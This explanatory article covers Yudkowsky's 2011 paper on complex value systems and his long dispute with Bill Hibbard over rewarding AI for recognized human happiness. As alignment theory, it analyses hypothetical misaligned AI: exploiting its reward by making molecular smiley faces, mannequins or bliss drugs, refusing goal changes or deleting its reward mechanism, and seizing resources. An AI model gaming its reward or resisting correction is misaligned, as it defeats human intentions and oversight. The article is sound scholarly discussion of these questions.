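# Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" and the dispute with Bill Hibbard

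## The 2011 paper and the proposal it criticized

In 2011 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent machine with any short, simple goal would produce a future almost empty of value, even to people who don't care whether the future stays human. One of his main examples was a design that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had published ten years earlier, in which machines would be rewarded for human happiness as they recognized it in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was attacking an absurdly poor version of the design. Their dispute ran, with long gaps, from 2003 to 2012.

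Yudkowsky was a co-founder and research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in San Francisco, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to lower the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems. Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem since at least June 2001, the date of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly", with a capital F, for an AI that acts benevolently, whether or not its manner is friendly.

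Hibbard came to the subject from computer graphics. He worked on data visualization software at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and had been interested in machine intelligence since a course he took in 1969. His fears about it were mostly political. In *Goodbye*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that the danger was less that machines would take control from humans than that they would let a small group of humans take control from democratic government. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) described the 2001 text as mainly about the politics of safe AI, with an informal sketch of a technical solution. Yudkowsky thought the technical problem was the hard part, so he criticized the few sentences that Hibbard had treated as a sketch.

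### The paper and its two versions

The shorter version, Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), is on pages 388 to 393 of the proceedings of AGI-11, the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at the human level and beyond), which met in Mountain View, California, that August. Reviewers accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. The volume also contains Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Under his abstract, Yudkowsky called his paper "a much-shortened form of a longer paper" and gave the address of the full text on SIAI's website. Most people know the argument by the longer paper's title, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures".

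MIRI's list of publications cites the proceedings paper under the longer title. So does *Three new papers on AI risk*, a post that listed the paper as one of only five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011. The paper does not appear under that title in Springer's volume.

In the abstract, Yudkowsky states the problem of Friendly AI as ensuring that the creation of a generally intelligent, self-improving and eventually superintelligent system has a positive outcome. He says that people who meet this problem for the first time tend either to propose a simple design that they say will be enough, or to deny that there is a problem, arguing that "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky concludes that Friendly AI is solvable, "but not simply or trivially so". He recommends starting from "detailed learning of and inheritance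 from human values" and then refining what the machine has learned by organizing it and reflecting on it.

Hibbard stands in the paper for the people with a simple design. Two of the nine references in the short version are to him, one to the 2001 text and one to an email message. (Yudkowsky dates the message 2004. It is almost certainly from the exchange of June 2006, since the web address he gives for it refers to a chapter on AI risk that the two men argued about that month.)

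### Four terms

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Hibbard imagined a machine that talks with billions of people at once and has insights like Newton's and Einstein's in every thought.

A utility function scores outcomes so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose a delivery robot's function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to a late one. Parcels sent by the highway arrive on time nine times in ten, for an expected score of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Parcels sent by the back road arrive on time six times in ten, for an expected score of 6, so the robot takes the highway. The scenery on the back road doesn't affect the choice because the function assigns it no points.

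Supervised learning means learning from labeled examples how to classify new cases. Yudkowsky made up a small supervised learning problem during the 2006 exchange, and Hibbard (2006) quoted it in full in his reply of June 15. The learner gets three smiles labeled "plus" and twelve other items (six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car) labeled "minus". It then has to classify new items, including some of kinds that were not among the examples.

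Reinforcement learning means using a reward signal to learn how to behave. For example, a program can learn backgammon by playing thousands of games and getting a point for each win. Nobody tells it which moves were good, so it has to work that out from the results.

Hibbard's usage was broader than this, which caused some of the later dispute. In the same message he described reinforcement learning as the statement of a problem that many algorithms might solve, including some nobody had yet found. He counted natural selection as an instance, since survival rewards some mutations over others, and the scientific method as another, since successful predictions reward theories. He also said that by "supervised learning" in 2001 he had meant reinforcement that comes from outside trainers, though the phrase does not occur in the 2001 text. Yudkowsky took him to be proposing the standard technique,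 with its standard weaknesses, but Hibbard did not think he had proposed any particular technique.

### Hibbard's 2001 design

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) was written for readers interested in graphics, many of whom had heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak about intelligent machines at the SIGGRAPH 2000 conference. Kurzweil expected such machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought that was too optimistic and predicted them within about 100. He argued that machines much more intelligent than people would follow shortly afterwards, because intelligent machines would help with their own science and engineering, and that humans would then understand the machine's mind about as well as pets understand ours.

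Hibbard rejected the familiar idea of keeping superintelligent machines safe by giving them laws to follow. The idea came from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, then require it to obey orders, then to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Hibbard argued that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgment, which is why human societies employ judges. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws governing its behavior". He compared governing behavior by laws to building intelligence out of hand-written rules, as in the expert systems of earlier AI research, and thought that both fail.

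Hibbard's alternative starts from the premise that anything that learns needs values that reinforce some behaviors and discourage others. In animals these include eating, reproducing and avoiding pain, and in humans we call them emotions. The designers of a machine get to choose its values. If they choose well, the machine has no motive to look for loopholes, because its values already favor what the laws were meant to secure. Hibbard wanted its "primary, innate emotion" to be unconditional love for all humans, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and to prosper.

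In Hibbard's proposal, designers start with fairly simple machines, which learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones by their faces, voices and body language. Hibbard did not specify an algorithm or say who would supply the examples they would learn from. At this stage, nothing yet depends on the machines' output.

The designers then "hard-wire" the result of that learning into more complex and more intelligent machines, as their innate values. These machines receive a positive reward when the recognizer detects human happiness and a negative one when it detects unhappiness. They continue to learn how to behave, but by a fixed standard. Hibbard later explained "hard-wired" as meaning "static", and this was the first feature he gave up.

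Finally, Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to forecast human happiness, much as investors' learning programs already forecast the prices of securities, and that the forecasts should serve as the machines' values. Such a machine could presumably accept a child's tears at a vaccination for the sake of the healthy years afterwards, whereas a machine that responded only to present expressions would have no reason to. Hibbard added that machines could learn to predict measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, and take those as values too.

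Hibbard attached warnings that people who retell the proposal usually drop. He said designers should not reduce the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. Instead, it should follow the example of a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. It should not crave our company, though it might value our wanting its company, and it should have no values in its own interest. To his credit, Hibbard saw in 2001 that a badly chosen quantity could reward killing. However, his warnings deal with how to combine the happiness of many people and with what else the machine might want. He gave no comparable warning about the recognizer, the part that determines what counts as a happy human.

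The political half of the proposal was regulation. Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had called for a ban on intelligent machines, but Hibbard expected any ban to fail because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He thought voters would accept a rule that intelligent machines must love all humans, much as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He hoped to apply the same rule to people who moved their minds into machines.

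Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed more than the tone of their later messages suggests. Neither trusted a list of prohibitions, and both wanted a machine to learn its values from people. They disagreed about how much it would have to learn and whether a recognizer trained on expressions of happiness could capture that much.

### A column or a journal article?

Yudkowsky (2006), in a message to several mailing lists, said he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his idea, in 2001, in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". He explained that the editors of a forthcoming book had asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was arguing against. He had met most of those views in conversation or in emails, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a published paper.

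That description looks wrong. The text appeared in *Computer Graphics*, volume 35, number 1, on pages 11 to 13. MDWiki's *Computer Graphics (newsletter)* describes the publication as the newsletter of SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery, though it also carried papers and the proceedings of the group's conferences. The piece was an installment of VisFiles, a column Hibbard ran and sometimes opened to guests, and it began with the words "This column is about machine intelligence rather than visualization". In his farewell to VisFiles, he thanked editors and contributors but mentioned no referees. None of this proves that nobody reviewed the piece, and Hibbard added to the confusion by calling it "my 2001 paper" in 2006 and not objecting when Yudkowsky repeated the words "peer-reviewed journal". Still, three pages in his own column in a graphics newsletter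 are much closer to an opinion piece than to a refereed article.

This weakens the case for treating the wording of one paragraph as a considered technical specification. But the idea was not a passing remark, because Hibbard presented the column as a summary of a book draft that was already online, and by his own account he repeated the idea and cleaned it up in papers from 2004 and 2008. Yudkowsky had read the online book first and then searched Hibbard's articles for a quotable statement of the same idea. This may be why accounts of the dispute differ about the idea's source. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an AI alignment paper from August 2026, traces Yudkowsky's example to a book that Hibbard published in 2002, whereas the 2011 proceedings paper cites the column.

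### The dispute in dates

Most of the dates for Hibbard's side come from *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the web page on which Hibbard lists his writings.

- 2001: Hibbard's column appears in February, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in June.
- 2003: On May 9 Hibbard publishes his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky replies on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists within hours, and by the end of the month the two are arguing about happiness as a reward.
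- 2004: Hibbard revises his design in "Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research", a paper for a symposium of the AI association AAAI. Yudkowsky sets out his own later approach in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which Hibbard criticizes the following year.
- 2006: Yudkowsky circulates a draft chapter that quotes the 2001 column. Hibbard objects on June 5, Yudkowsky answers the next day, and Hibbard writes again on June 15. In the course of this exchange Yudkowsky says that he can't think offhand of one positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.
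- 2008: The chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", comes out in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky retells the 2006 exchange in the post *Magical Categories*. In the *Journal of Evolution & Technology* Hibbard publishes another version of his idea, under the title "The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract".
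- 2011: Yudkowsky's paper appears at AGI-11 in August. Hibbard has two papers of his own at the same conference.
- 2012: In September Hibbard publishes his note on the error in the 2001 column, in which he still rejects Yudkowsky's account of what the error was. He names a new paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", as the replacement for his earlier idea. In December that paper wins the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at AGI-12, and Hibbard becomes a research associate of the institute.

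## The argument that no short goal is enough

Yudkowsky worked out most of the argument before 2011, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* presents it only briefly. Several of the steps and most of the examples below come from those posts. The argument has four premises:

1. A machine pursues the goal it has, and nothing inside it supplies what the designer left out.
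2. A machine that can rewrite itself tends to keep its goal.
3. Humans value many things for their own sake, and these don't reduce to one another, so any full description of human values is long.
4. Leaving out or distorting one of these values can lose most of the value of the future.

If all four hold, a superintelligence with a short goal will build a future that lacks something essential, and it won't correct the mistake. The argument also assumes that such a machine would take the resources people need for anything better. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives the usual reason, which is that making paperclips and filling a galaxy with happy people both take matter and energy.

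### No ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) retells stories about beginning programmers. One student had to write a program to calculate an oatmeal cookie recipe for any number of people. The program began by telling the computer to preheat the oven to 350 and combine the ingredients in a large bowl, as if something in the computer already knew about ovens. The 2011 paper cites a web collection of such blunders.

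Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to expect a superintelligence to notice that its goal is silly and pick a better one, because whatever it uses to judge the goal is also part of its program. If the program ranks actions by the expected number of paperclips, learning that humans find paperclips pointless doesn't change the ranking.

More intelligence doesn't by itself give an AI better goals. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits can describe. There are up to two to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim that one argument persuades them all has that many chances to be false. This is a point about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

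The paper cites Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) for the second premise. Suppose a machine expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to writing poetry. It has to evaluate the switch with its current goal, so it declines. A parent would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children for much the same reason, even if the pill guaranteed contentment.

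However, a machine that prefers to keep its goal may fail to do so. MIRI conceded that an intelligence explosion might begin with cruder systems, such as ones that rewrite themselves with genetic algorithms, which don't preserve stable preferences. That weakens the premise, but a goal that drifts at random has no particular tendency to drift toward human values.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the Outcome Pump, a device that has no mind and contains a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible result a reset probability, the chance that the device rewinds time and lets events run again. The first run that isn't reset becomes what actually happens.

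The final probability of a result with original probability p and reset probability r is therefore proportional to p × (1 − r). For a fair coin with r = 0.99 for heads and r = 0.01 for tails, this product is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails. The odds in favor of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

Now suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners, so you use a photograph to identify your mother and make the reset probability fall as she gets farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which increases the distance. The Pump also has a Regret Button, and its settings make any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely, but a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

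The likelihood of such a disaster depends on how steeply the reset probability falls with distance, which Yudkowsky leaves open. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters carry her 30 meters away and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 60 meters. If doubling the distance only doubles the chance of escaping a reset, the rescue is still 5,000 times more likely than the explosion, so a weak Pump would mostly do what you hoped. If the chance of escape grows tenfold with every 5 meters, the explosion is a million times more likely than the rescue to escape a reset, which makes it 100 times more likely overall.

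If you forbid explosions, your mother could still fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Luke Muehlhauser's *Value is Complex and Fragile* (2012) describes a much more careful wish, that within ten minutes she be sitting in the chair next to you, physically and mentally unharmed. Thirteen firefighters then rush into the house at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

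Each patch rules out the disaster you have just thought of and leaves the Pump indifferent to everything you still haven't mentioned. People don't carry around a stored rule against blowing up a burning building with their mother in it. They imagine the explosion, foresee that she would die, and reject the plan because they want her to live. They also want her healthy and not traumatized, and they might accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbor. To finish the patching you would have to record a verdict on every possible course of events in advance, or else give the device the values that produce your verdicts. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. (In 2024 he added a note that the story is about how much information a goal has to contain, not about what an AI can understand.)

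### How long is the description?

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a million zeros, but usually no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin flips. Yudkowsky holds that the complexity of human values is large, though finite because brains are finite, but he gives no figure.

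Yudkowsky's main evidence in the 2011 paper is a list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, taken from the philosopher William Frankena's *Ethics* (1973 edition). The list includes pleasure and health, but also knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, self-expression, adventure and a good reputation.

*Complexity of value*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, offers a way to test whether one value explains the others. For example, people might value freedom only because free people tend to be happier. A machine whose only goal was happiness might well give people more freedom if it had little power. A very powerful one would look for the best means available, and might settle on a huge number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

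Yudkowsky made a related point in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) about people who want a superintelligence to maximize "complexity". They argue that family relationships are complex, so the machine would encourage mothers to love their children. But a machine searching for complexity would look for something more complex than a family. Anyone who recommends complexity because it protects parental love evidently already values parental love.

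*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, because people hold many of them only as means to something else. Someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it to avoid the flu, and an observer who knows they want to avoid the flu can infer that they want the vaccination. This is a good reason to think that a machine could work out many human preferences from a smaller number. It is a weaker objection to Frankena's list, which is meant to contain only things that people value for their own sake.

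Arbital also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a short formula exists, because fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is much smaller, below 1 in 2^79, because ten bytes are 80 bits.) But this holds for strings picked at random, and a table of planetary positions looks as patternless as a random string to someone who doesn't know the law of gravity. The calculation puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found a short formula for human values, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

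Taken literally, the thesis may be false. A short program could in principle simulate evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appeared, and then extract its values. Arbital acknowledges this possibility but excludes it, because the program would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy billions of intelligent species. The article also excludes goals that tell a machine to find out what humans want. The remaining thesis is narrower and more plausible: no short goal leads to a good future if a feasible machine could use it and it doesn't refer back to humans.

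### Complexity and fragility

MIRI illustrated fragility with a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to him.

The example also shows that fragility differs from complexity, because a phone number is fragile but very short. A photograph is a large file, but changing one pixel barely matters. If human values were like the photograph, a designer could miss a few details and still get a very good future. The designer would have to get every detail right if values were like the phone number, but could write them all down. The argument works only if values are both complex and fragile. It also depends on the orthogonality thesis, since otherwise a clever enough machine might arrive at the right values on its own.

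In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined three minds that each have nearly all human values. The first lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. The second cares about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends when it is doing neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the third mind is possible. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

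These are thought experiments, and a phone number is only an analogy. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They call an agent's value function "catastrophic" if ever stronger optimization of it drives human value down to its lowest possible level. In their simplest example, an agent controls two railroad switches, which gives four possible states:

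| State of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three states out of four, and it chooses the crash.

The same thing can happen in a continuous world. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's value function g differs from the human value function f by more than some tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that however small α and β are, some catastrophic g still meets this guarantee. One such g is f with a very thin spike added at the state humans consider worst. The spike is too narrow for the guarantee to rule out, but a strong optimizer will seek out that state.

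They also found that a value function can include everything that matters and still lead to a bad outcome. In another example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its value function can increase with each of these and still be highest when satisfaction is zero, because the agent trades one off against the other at the wrong rate.

All of these results show that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The authors call the spiked function unnatural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Yudkowsky's argument needs the stronger claim, which nobody has proved, that a designer who omits something will probably make one of the fatal omissions.

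### Simple futures and simple values

Even if human values are complex, the future that best satisfies them could be simple. Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) describes an alien that has all the usual human values but also wants, far more than anything else, to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure. The alien behaves much like a person while that goal is out of reach, but once it has a superintelligence, its other values hardly matter.

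Dai suspected that something similar might be true of us, because a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most human desires and only a few would keep growing. Suppose friendship can add at most 100 points to the value of the future, while some other good adds one point per star. With a hundred billion stars, a machine that ignored friendship and pursued only the other good could still achieve almost all of the possible value.

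As Dai acknowledges in the post, this works only if the values are added together. If they are multiplied, a single value at zero makes the total zero. Yudkowsky's examples seem to involve values that multiply, since a billion identical experiences aren't worth much more than one, and discoveries that nobody is conscious of may be worth nothing. Much of the disagreement about fragility is about which human values add and which multiply.

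In 2011 Dai raised a more basic doubt. The values at issue are the ones people would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their principles and judgments until the two are consistent. This process would presumably remove some of the complexity of human behavior, such as an addict's urge to gamble. Dai could imagine giving up even boredom, and had found no reason to keep it except perhaps a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge.

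Defenders of complexity replied that human brains contain much accidental detail, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if reflection reduced it all to one simple principle. They added that even utilitarianism, supposedly the simplest moral theory, leaves open whether to maximize total or average happiness, how to count identical copies of a person, and what to do about infinite populations. A version complete enough to run a machine might therefore not be simple. MIRI states without argument that values remain complex in reflective equilibrium, and the question still seems open.

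Commenters on Dai's 2010 post raised moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Realists may expect moral truth to be simple, much as physicists expect simple laws. In a survey cited in the comments, 56.3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward realism and 27.7 percent toward anti-realism. If a simple moral truth exists, the third premise is doubtful. Designers would still have to discover that truth and build it into the machine's goals, because by the orthogonality thesis a machine could have this knowledge and still pursue other goals.

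### Would any intelligent machine get bored?

Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it has found. So perhaps boredom would arise in any intelligent machine as a way to search efficiently.

Yudkowsky answered this in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). A paperclip maximizer would first put a lot of resources into researching better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As it found fewer improvements, it would do less research, and eventually it would use the best known method over and over. Humans want a steady supply of novelty even when it has no other use. Boredom may have evolved because it made us explore, but we now value novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

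A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 paper objected that exploration wouldn't end so soon, because a machine with any goal would have to learn how to expand through a galaxy, and the experiments would be enormous and take a very long time. This seems right, and the dull phase may begin much later than Yudkowsky suggests. But a long research program on harvesting stars doesn't require art, friendship or anyone who enjoys the work, so it wouldn't by itself be a civilization.

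### Is it parochial to insist on human values?

Some people would rather let future minds develop as they like than bind them to human preferences. Yudkowsky has a good deal of sympathy for this view. In *Value is Fragile* he wrote that "if things go right", the future will be a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures and projects he could never understand.

Yudkowsky replies in the longer 2011 paper that the wish to let other minds flourish is itself a human value. Natural selection has no such wish and does nothing to spare gazelles an agonizing death. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't ask whether it was being narrow-minded. If people don't try to shape the future, Yudkowsky argues, the likely result is a sterile universe that the cosmopolitans would hate too. In *Cosmopolitan value* (2017), he added that people who knew more and thought longer might come to value much that seems bizarre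 to them today.

I think this reply succeeds against anyone who objects because they care about diverse and happy minds. Yudkowsky's supporting claim that most random utility functions lead to boring futures is less convincing. Nobody picks a machine's goal at random, so the claim is weak evidence about the goals that designers would produce.

### Inheriting values instead of writing them down

Yudkowsky recommended that a machine, once it has learned human values, refine them toward reflective equilibrium. For example, someone might believe that all suffering matters equally but feel indifferent to the suffering of fish. The two conflict, so on reflection the person would change the principle or the feeling. The machine would have to work out where such adjustments lead and act on the result.

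MIRI calls this approach "indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of its attractions is that the designers' own moral views matter less. Two teams that both do it correctly could produce about equally good futures, even if one team is 20 percent kinder.

The instruction to find out what humans would want on reflection is rather short, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the detail is in the humans it refers to. The title of the longer paper still needs a careful reading, since a simple procedure might be enough to obtain the complex values that are required. Hibbard's 2001 design also had machines learn from people, so the complexity of value isn't enough to show whether that design would fail.

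### Whose values?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2024 whether the fragility premise also applies to differences between humans. If a small error in a machine's values leads to a worthless future, then a small difference between two people's values might matter as much. A superintelligence that faithfully served your neighbor might build a future nearly worthless to you. Few people who worry about AI believe that, but it's hard to see why the premise should apply only to machines.

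The usual reply is that humans share a brain design and a long evolutionary history, so their values would converge if they reflected well. Dai doubted this, because people start with different intuitions and reflection could drive them further apart. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines how likely people with power are to converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. If they would, even a global dictator might bring about a mostly great future. Carlsmith also noted that the worry about fragility is much stronger when optimization is extreme, as the two settings of the Outcome Pump suggest. A human who shares power with others doesn't optimize the universe for one set of values.

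"No Easy Eutopia", a 2025 essay from the research organization Forethought, examines how wide a range of futures would be close to the best possible. The answer depends on the moral view. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a near-best future probably requires using almost all resources in some very specific way, and most pleasant futures capture only a small fraction of the possible value. If value levels off once a civilization is flourishing, the range can be much wider, though perhaps not if small amounts of suffering or injustice count heavily against the total. The essay concludes that the range is narrow on most plausible views.

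Even if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, it doesn't follow that a future without detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth, as Yudkowsky concluded. Forethought's *Better Futures* works through a case in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and the future, if it survives, is 10 percent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much. But even the future that gets only 10 percent could be full of people living wonderful lives.

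## Would a machine rewarded by happiness make smiley faces?

Hibbard's machines were supposed to learn about happiness from people. Yudkowsky thought they would learn the wrong idea of it, or learn the right one and do something terrible with it. The two first argued about this in December 2002 on the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky wrote that a simple system driven by reward and punishment would "short out" once it could modify itself. Rewards change a system's goals, he argued, so a system that could edit its own code would delete the reward mechanism to protect its current goals. Hibbard answered, then and in various forms for years afterwards, that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner, one that had no model of the world and so couldn't work out which of its actions had led to which results.

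### Drugs and mannequins

In May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged people who wanted AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make things safer. Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns, and runs faster than a set limit (he guessed 10^15 operations per second), must start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts in human behavior would train a recognizer, like the one in his 2001 design, to supply that reward.

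Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", evidently a bliss drug, would satisfy this rule, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

Hibbard replied the next morning that a loop which satisfies immediate values has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts long-term effects, so it would come to equate human happiness with such things as a loving family, enough food, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness with such things as loneliness and drug addiction. In his example, a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth and milk, and these simple values grow into rich ones as the baby learns about her. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved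 him, and that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This doesn't answer the objection. A good model of the world would include the fact that friends and freedom make people smile, but also that a mannequin can have a smile molded onto it. Planning for the long term doesn't favor the people, since mannequins take fewer resources to make and last longer. The example of the wife works because Hibbard loved her and not only the sound. Someone who valued only the sound would accept the tape recording. Babies do grow into people who love their mothers, but Hibbard simply asserted that any truly intelligent machine would develop in the same way.

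Hibbard made a better point about SIAI's guidelines, the alternative to his proposal. Yudkowsky's objection applies to any goal defined by something a machine can observe. Hibbard thought the guidelines avoided this objection only by leaving their value words undefined, which let designers interpret them however they liked.

### Tanks and smiley faces

Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in the draft chapter he circulated in June 2006. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 paragraph and followed it with a story about the US Army, which he told at more length in *Magical Categories*. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of empty forest. The network correctly classified all of another 100 photos they had kept back for testing, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed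 the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

Yudkowsky called this a parable that might or might not be fact, since he had never found an original source. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin has since said the story came from him. By his account, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles in the 1960s showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in pictures, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. In his version, the pictures with tanks were the sunny ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right about the network.

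In the chapter, Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained on smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way. If so, would a superintelligence rewarded by that network tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces?

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed a network like the army's. He also said that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and no smiley face would fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

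The contradiction disappears if the intelligence and the reward come from different parts of the machine, as they did in the 2001 design with its fixed recognizer. The intelligent part could know that a smiley face isn't a person and still be rewarded for making the face. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his reply of June 6. The AI is the code, so there is no separate AI to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get a chance to teach it that those don't count. Once it can make them, their vast number outweighs the trainers' frowns.

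Hibbard's prediction about accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a recognizer as good as he expected would reject ordinary smiley faces. But its designers would have measured its accuracy on things that already exist, while a superintelligence would search among everything it could build for whatever scored highest. A strong optimizer can easily find errors that are too rare to show up in testing, such as the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof.

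### Telling things apart and classifying them

On June 12 Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. He called this trivial because the two images have different pixels, and a program only has to check whether they are equal. Classifying them requires deciding which ones count as examples of happiness, and the pixels don't determine that. If the army had wanted to detect cloudy days, the stupid network would have been the one that learned to detect tanks from the same photos and labels.

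He illustrated this with his small learning problem of three smiles labeled "plus" and twelve other items labeled "minus". After training on these, the machine becomes superintelligent and meets 18 new items, including galaxies and nanofactories (imagined factories that build things molecule by molecule). Two of the possible ways to sort them are:

| New items | What the designer wants | What the machine might do |
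|---|---|---|
| 2 human smiles | plus | plus |
| 3 molecular smiley faces | minus | plus |
| 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats | minus | minus |
| 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | minus | minus |

Both columns agree with every label in the training set, and so does every other way to sort the new items. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways in total.

In 2008 Yudkowsky counted the ways to sort images of realistic size into two classes, plus and minus. The count is easier to follow with two-pixel images, where each pixel is black or white. There are four such images and 2^4 = 16 ways to sort them. Each label a learner sees rules out half of the remaining ways, so after three images have been labeled, two ways are left, which differ on the fourth image. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. There are 2^65536 such images, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort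 them. A learner that treated all these ways as equally likely would have to see the label of every possible image before it knew how to classify them all.

Every practical learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some ways of sorting over others. Yudkowsky concluded that more computing power wouldn't help, since a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

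The numbers are less damning than they look, because they are just as large for a child, who learns to recognize smiles from far fewer than 2^65536 examples. It follows from them that labels alone are not enough to teach a learner what a smile is, but not that a machine's bias would differ disastrously from a human's. That depends on how the machine learns, which Hibbard had deliberately left open.

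### Rewarding agreement

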